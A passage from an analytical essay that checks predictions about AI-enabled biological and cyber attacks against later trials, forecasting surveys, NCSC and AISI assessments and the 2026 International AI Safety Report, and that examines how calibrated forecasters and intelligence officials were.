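Amodei's prediction has two parts, one about what AI would be able to do and one about what would happen without guardrails, and the two are assessed separately.

| Prediction | Strict reading | Lenient reading | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13. AI able to fill in all the missing pieces | reliably enough for a complete, workable plan by July 2025: contradicted | expert-level help at every stage by July 2026, with some errors: supported | partly borne out |
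| 13. Many more people able to attack if guardrails are missing | more people able to by July 2025: no good evidence | more people able to by July 2026: undecided | cannot be settled |
| 14. Models that could truly aid misuse might be available in 2024 | clear uplift from a model of 2024: no good evidence | some measurable uplift from a model of 2024: undecided | cannot be settled |

Prediction 13 could be called a hit because AI's knowledge of biology improved about as fast as Amodei expected. By mid-2025, models were beating specialists on practical questions and greatly improving beginners' plans, and two leading companies could no longer rule out that AI could seriously help novices.

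The argument for calling the prediction a miss depends on the word "all". Active Site's beginners got wrong advice about a harmless procedure in the month the forecast period began. In 2026, PhD-level biologists using one of the strongest models still did not produce a fully viable plan. On balance, Amodei was right about the direction and roughly right about the speed, but he overestimated how complete and reliable the help would be. Prediction 13 counts as partly correct because the words quoted in the original list are about capability.

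At Los Alamos, people using a model from late 2024 did better than those without it, which gives prediction 14 some support. OpenAI's trial found at most a mild effect and Anthropic's laboratory pilot found none, which is some evidence against it. The evidence can't decide the matter, because the two laboratory pilots had 18 participants between them and OpenAI's trial used a model from 2023.

Casagrande was wrong in his firmer forecast that by the end of 2024 models would make few enough errors to support a scientific project with many steps. They were still making too many in the summer of 2025, although they have since improved. He also expected people to get better at using LLMs, but Active Site's trial showed little sign of that. The LLM group's confidence in the models fell between the second week and the eighth, and the heaviest users were no more likely than the lightest to succeed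 at growing cells.

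## How officials compare with other forecasters and with their own later assessments

Like Casagrande and Amodei, many other forecasters expected too much of AI in the laboratory. Before Active Site published the results of its trial with beginners, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked 30 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to estimate the share of beginners who would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The last column of the table divides the share with LLMs by the share without them.

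| | Internet only | With LLMs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The overall median of 27% implied that about 21 of the 77 beginners with LLMs would succeed, but only four did, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

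The virologists were the least accurate about how many beginners would succeed, but they expected LLMs to make the smallest relative difference. The superforecasters expected LLMs to double the success rate, and the trial was too small to rule that out. The results are therefore much better evidence against the forecasts of how many people would succeed than against the forecasts of how much LLMs would help.

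The superforecasters came closest, but the groups were small and none of the differences between them was statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues redrew random samples from the answers, the superforecasters had the lowest medians and the virologists the highest in more than three-quarters of the draws, so the ordering is probably real. But the trial was only one test of skill, and anyone who habitually guesses low would have done well on it.

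The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change seems right, because the trial tested only one of the things an attacker would need. If a later trial found that 25% of beginners succeeded with LLMs and 5% without, the median forecaster would put the risk at 0.7%. But the median forecast for the LLM group's success rate was 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

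### Forecasters who expected too little

On tests of what AI can do, forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake and expected too little progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about threats to humanity and the technology behind them. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. The questions about AI included four benchmarks, and AI beat expectations on all four. For example, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of that happening so early, and experts 8.6%. Across the four benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

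These four results probably reflect one misjudgement about how fast AI would progress, so they shouldn't count as four separate failures. In the same tournament, both groups expected another technology to progress faster than it did, greatly overestimating how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air by 2024. Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

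Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The same rules would have produced most of the official 2023 predictions that held up. Someone who extended existing trends would have predicted more ransomware attacks, larger fraud losses and more use of AI by criminals. Someone who assumed no change would have predicted that hackers would still need people for the hard parts and that terrorists would still struggle to get materials. Neither rule would have led anyone to predict that within two years an AI agent would do most of the work in a break-in, and the officials didn't predict it either.

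Biology experts also underestimated how quickly AI would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters on when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of fixing failed experiments. Most thought this would happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

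The median expert in that study put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI passed the virology test. AI then passed the test, but the panel that Parry and colleagues surveyed later in 2025 still gave a median of 0.3% for a similar event. The panels were different, so the experts did not necessarily contradict themselves. Still, the results suggest that people are poor at predicting how much a new capability would worry them, which is a reason to be careful with conditional forecasts like Amodei's.

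Even people who expect AI to advance quickly can underestimate it. In a survey that the research group Epoch AI helped to analyse, 421 people made predictions for 2025, and half of them thought machines would outdo humans at every task by 2030. The best score on a set of professional hacking challenges was 35% at the time. The respondents' median forecast for the end of the year was 62%, and the actual score was 82%.

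They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the biological and chemical danger from its models to "High", which it did. The forecasters misjudged OpenAI's decision, but they may have been right about how much LLMs could help beginners, since OpenAI raised the rating as a precaution and Active Site's trial found no significant help. Epoch AI's conclusion that they had underestimated this help is therefore doubtful.

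### How people can make both mistakes

A forecaster can underestimate a model and still overestimate what people will achieve with it, because the result also depends on the user. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a model knows everything a beginner needs, and a 50% chance that the beginner will ask the right questions, notice the mistakes and manage the lab work. She predicts that 25% of beginners will succeed. If the true figures are 90% and 6%, only about 5% will. She greatly underestimated the model, yet the success rate she predicted was nearly five times too high.

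That example uses invented numbers, but it fits Zhang's study, in which beginners using LLMs often did worse than the LLMs did alone.

The pattern may have other explanations. The evidence for the two mistakes comes from different panels, and the people who forecast Active Site's results did so after the surprising virology score, so they may have overcorrected. The pattern also isn't universal. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, forecasters underestimated a practical effect of AI by almost half. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the real figure was $30.4 billion.

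British officials made a similar pair of mistakes about hacking. The NCSC expected AI to give attackers minimal help inside a victim's network, which was an underestimate. It was also almost certain that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks, but nobody has been able to show that AI caused the increases that followed.

### How well calibrated intelligence agencies are

Some intelligence agencies have left records long enough to show how well calibrated they are. Mandel and Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian intelligence analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their Brier score, on which lower is better, was 0.074, compared with 0.25 for someone who always said 50%.

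That score is the sum of 0.240 for variability and 0.016 for calibration error, minus 0.182 for discrimination. Most of the calibration error was underconfidence, meaning the analysts claimed less certainty than their knowledge justified. They were most cautious about questions that were difficult or important to ministers. A simple correction, which among other changes turned a stated 90% into 100% and 75% into 90%, cut the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies by almost two-thirds.

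Tetlock and Mellers suspected that the questions had been fairly easy, noting that 96% of the forecasts covered less than a year and that the analysts got an almost perfect score on more than half. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes examined another 3,622 forecasts and were able to score 2,013 of them. These analysts were also well calibrated and underconfident, and the researchers found no evidence that they did well mainly because the topics were easy.

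A much larger test of national security officials found severe overconfidence. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Friedman collected more than 63,000 judgements from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials at four defence colleges, who came from over 40 NATO allies and partners. Each official judged how likely 30 to 40 statements were to be true. Statements they thought 90% likely were true 57% of the time. When they answered in words, statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time. The average Brier score was 0.280, so a typical official would have done better by answering 50% to everything.

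Friedman also found that officials tend to overestimate the chance that whatever statement they are asked about is true. For example, he asked some of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than Islamic State since 2010, and others for the chance of the reverse. The two average answers should add up to 100% or slightly less. Across 280 such pairs, they added up to 110%. This bias matters for AI warnings because a threat assessment is largely a list of bad things that might happen, and its writers spend less time on the opposite statements.

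The Canadian and NATO results conflict less than they seem to. The Canadian analysts were specialists who made forecasts as part of their job, consulted colleagues and had to defend each forecast to a manager. Friedman's officials worked alone on survey questions that someone else had picked, and he presents the results as a measure of intuition. Two minutes of reading about earlier participants' overconfidence improved the officials' average score from 0.291 to 0.274.

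The British AI predictions came from a formal process like the Canadian one, which is a reason to expect better than Friedman's figures. But the Canadians usually forecast less than a year ahead, about a region that some of them had studied for years, while the British forecast up to two years ahead, about a technology that had only just reached the public. A closer parallel may be American intelligence estimates about which countries would seek nuclear weapons, another technical, secretive subject with few past cases. Friedman cites Nicholas Miller, who studied 199 of these judgements and found that they were quite overconfident at first and improved over time.

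### What the NCSC changed in 2025

The NCSC updated its forecast on 7 May 2025 in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. Comparing it with the earlier forecast shows where the agency changed its mind.

| Subject | January 2024 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume and impact of attacks | almost certain to increase within two years | highly likely to increase by 2027 | lowered |
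| Finding and exploiting software flaws | limited help, highly likely only for attackers who were already capable | highly likely to be the most significant development | raised |
| Phishing and other deception | the main way AI would help attackers | one of several existing uses | no longer first |
| Fully automated advanced attacks | no explicit judgement | unlikely by 2027 | added |
| Moving through a network | minimal help or none | no explicit judgement | dropped |
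| Ransomware | AI likely to contribute | no explicit judgement | dropped |
| Technical breakthroughs | assumes none | "Technical surprise is likely" | reversed |

The discoveries of 2026 showed that the largest change, on software flaws, was an improvement. The NCSC still expected only highly capable states to get the full benefit of AI, because of the money, data and expertise required. But it now thought most other attackers would use or adapt models that were already on sale or free to download, as they had been doing.

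It is less clear that the agency lowered its forecast for the number of attacks. In its key judgements, it wrote that AI would almost certainly make parts of an intrusion more effective, "leading to an increase in frequency and intensity of cyber threats". A few paragraphs later, it called an increase in volume and impact "highly likely". On the British scale, "almost certain" means at least 95% and "highly likely" means 80 to 90%. A reader could quote either forecast, but the lower range fits the evidence better.

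Dropping the assumption about breakthroughs made it easier to hold the agency to its forecast. In 2025 the agency told readers to expect surprises but still called fully automated advanced attacks unlikely, so it could not blame a surprise if that forecast turned out to be wrong.

The NCSC wrote that its update "builds on" the 2024 assessment, but it did not evaluate its earlier predictions. Although some of them still had eight months to run, the one about more advanced uses before 2025 had expired four months earlier, and the agency could have reported on it briefly. It also left out the sign it had told readers in 2024 to watch for, a rise in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks.

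The NCSC's press release was more alarming than the update itself. In the update, the agency wrote that "there is a risk" that developers will put a quick release ahead of security, and gave no probability. In the press release, it wrote that developers "will almost certainly" do so, which means a probability of at least 95% on the agency's own scale.

Another British body, the AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute), has been much more open about correcting itself. AISI estimates how long a hacking task an AI model can complete by itself, measured by the time a human expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives its successive estimates. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is nearly a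 sixfold increase each year. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then far exceeded both trends.

AISI published the old numbers next to the new ones, so readers can see that its first estimate was too slow, and by how much. It also listed the weaknesses in its method, including that only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Its tests use systems with no active defenders, which is another limitation. But AISI was revising a measurement, which is easier to admit to than a failed prediction, and it stated that the trend was not a forecast.

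### From the Bletchley papers to the 2026 report

Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned the *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, and Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the interim version in May 2024. Its 75 contributors were more hesitant than British officials had been six months earlier. They listed AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks among the risks that "could emerge", and added that researchers disagreed about how likely these were.

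In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups were actively using AI in their cyberattacks. But it said it "remains uncertain" whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks. Two years earlier, the NCSC had been almost certain that it would. According to the 2026 report, AI had very likely contributed to the rise in phishing, but its part in the growth of data theft was probably limited.

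British officials had expected risks to political systems to become as significant as digital risks by 2025, but a later assessment rated the political risk lower. Bengio and colleagues described the real-world use of AI for manipulation as "documented but not yet widespread", though they thought it might increase as models improved.

On weapons, officials in 2023 were almost certain that dependence on physical supply chains would continue to impede sophisticated attacks. Bengio and colleagues, with two more years of data, were less confident and found it difficult to assess how much material barriers still held people back. The evidence to the end of 2025 suggests these barriers were still there.

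The difference comes partly from who wrote the documents. The 2023 papers were government documents, one of which drew on secret intelligence. More than 100 independent experts produced the 2026 report from public research, with guidance from a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The report does not represent the views of any government, so it is a second opinion on the 2023 predictions, which Britain has not formally revised. Bengio and colleagues tracked changes since their own previous edition, published in January 2025. They also added forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute that can be scored later.

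None of the governments, agencies or companies behind the seventeen predictions seems to have published a scorecard of how they turned out.

### What forecasters gain from their wording

Mandel and Barnes give several reasons why intelligence organisations rarely measure the accuracy of their forecasts. Analysts seldom use numbers, and nobody routinely records what happened afterwards. The organisations may also worry about what the results would show.

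When nobody scores its forecasts, an agency's main feedback is blame, and people blame it more for missing a disaster than for a false alarm. Tetlock and Mellers describe how analysts warn sooner after a damaging miss and wait longer after an embarrassing false alarm. This only changes the threshold for raising the alarm, so analysts swap one kind of error for the other without getting better at telling real threats from imaginary ones.

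Fear of blame, however, doesn't always lead to exaggeration. If it did, the Canadian analysts would have been most alarmist about the questions that mattered most to ministers, but they were most cautious about those. The audience may explain the difference. The Canadians wrote confidential reports for senior officials who could question them, while the AI warnings of 2023 were public and came just before ministers hosted a summit on the subject.

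Companies can gain from making their models sound powerful or safe. Many respondents to the survey that Epoch AI analysed expected companies to prefer sounding safe, and so to avoid publishing high scores on hacking tests. Companies published them anyway, which is one reason the forecasts were too low. This is some evidence that companies would rather look capable than harmless, at least on tests that defenders also care about.

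A company can also stop measuring what a forecast was about. OpenAI used to rate how well its models could persuade people as part of its safety framework, and the 2025 survey asked whether that rating would rise to "High". OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, so the question was never answered. The company may have had good reasons. A government agency can similarly leave a subject out of its next assessment, as the NCSC did with ransomware.

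Vague wording protects an author from being proved wrong, even when it is unintentional. Even among the Canadian forecasts with numerical probabilities, about 20% had no clear outcome, usually because the event was too loosely defined. Those analysts had little to gain from being vague, since they avoided the safe middle of the scale and gave high or low probabilities. Defining a future event precisely is hard, and an official who expects no one to check the prediction has little reason to make the effort.

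Officials can reply that warnings shouldn't be judged by scoring them as predictions, because their purpose is to get people to act. The NCSC says its assessments are meant to inform policy and improve the country's cyber security, and in a 2025 press release it told organisations that it was essential to act. Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, but if they wait for proof, the harm may already have happened.

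The reply is strong for rare disasters. In the institute's study of biological risk, experts imagined that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The median expert put the yearly risk of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 1.25%, or 0.4% if AI companies made their safeguards hard to get round and DNA suppliers had to screen customers and orders. If those figures are right, the precautions would save at least 850 lives a year on average (0.85% of 100,000). Yet even at a 1.25% risk, 79 years out of 80 would pass without such an epidemic, and the warning would look like a false alarm.

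That argument justifies warning people about unlikely events, but not calling them likely. An official who thinks a disaster has a 1% chance can say so and explain why preventing it is worth the money. If she writes "almost certainly" to get attention, a minister with ten warnings can't tell which threat to spend money on first, and people will take the next "almost certainly" less seriously.
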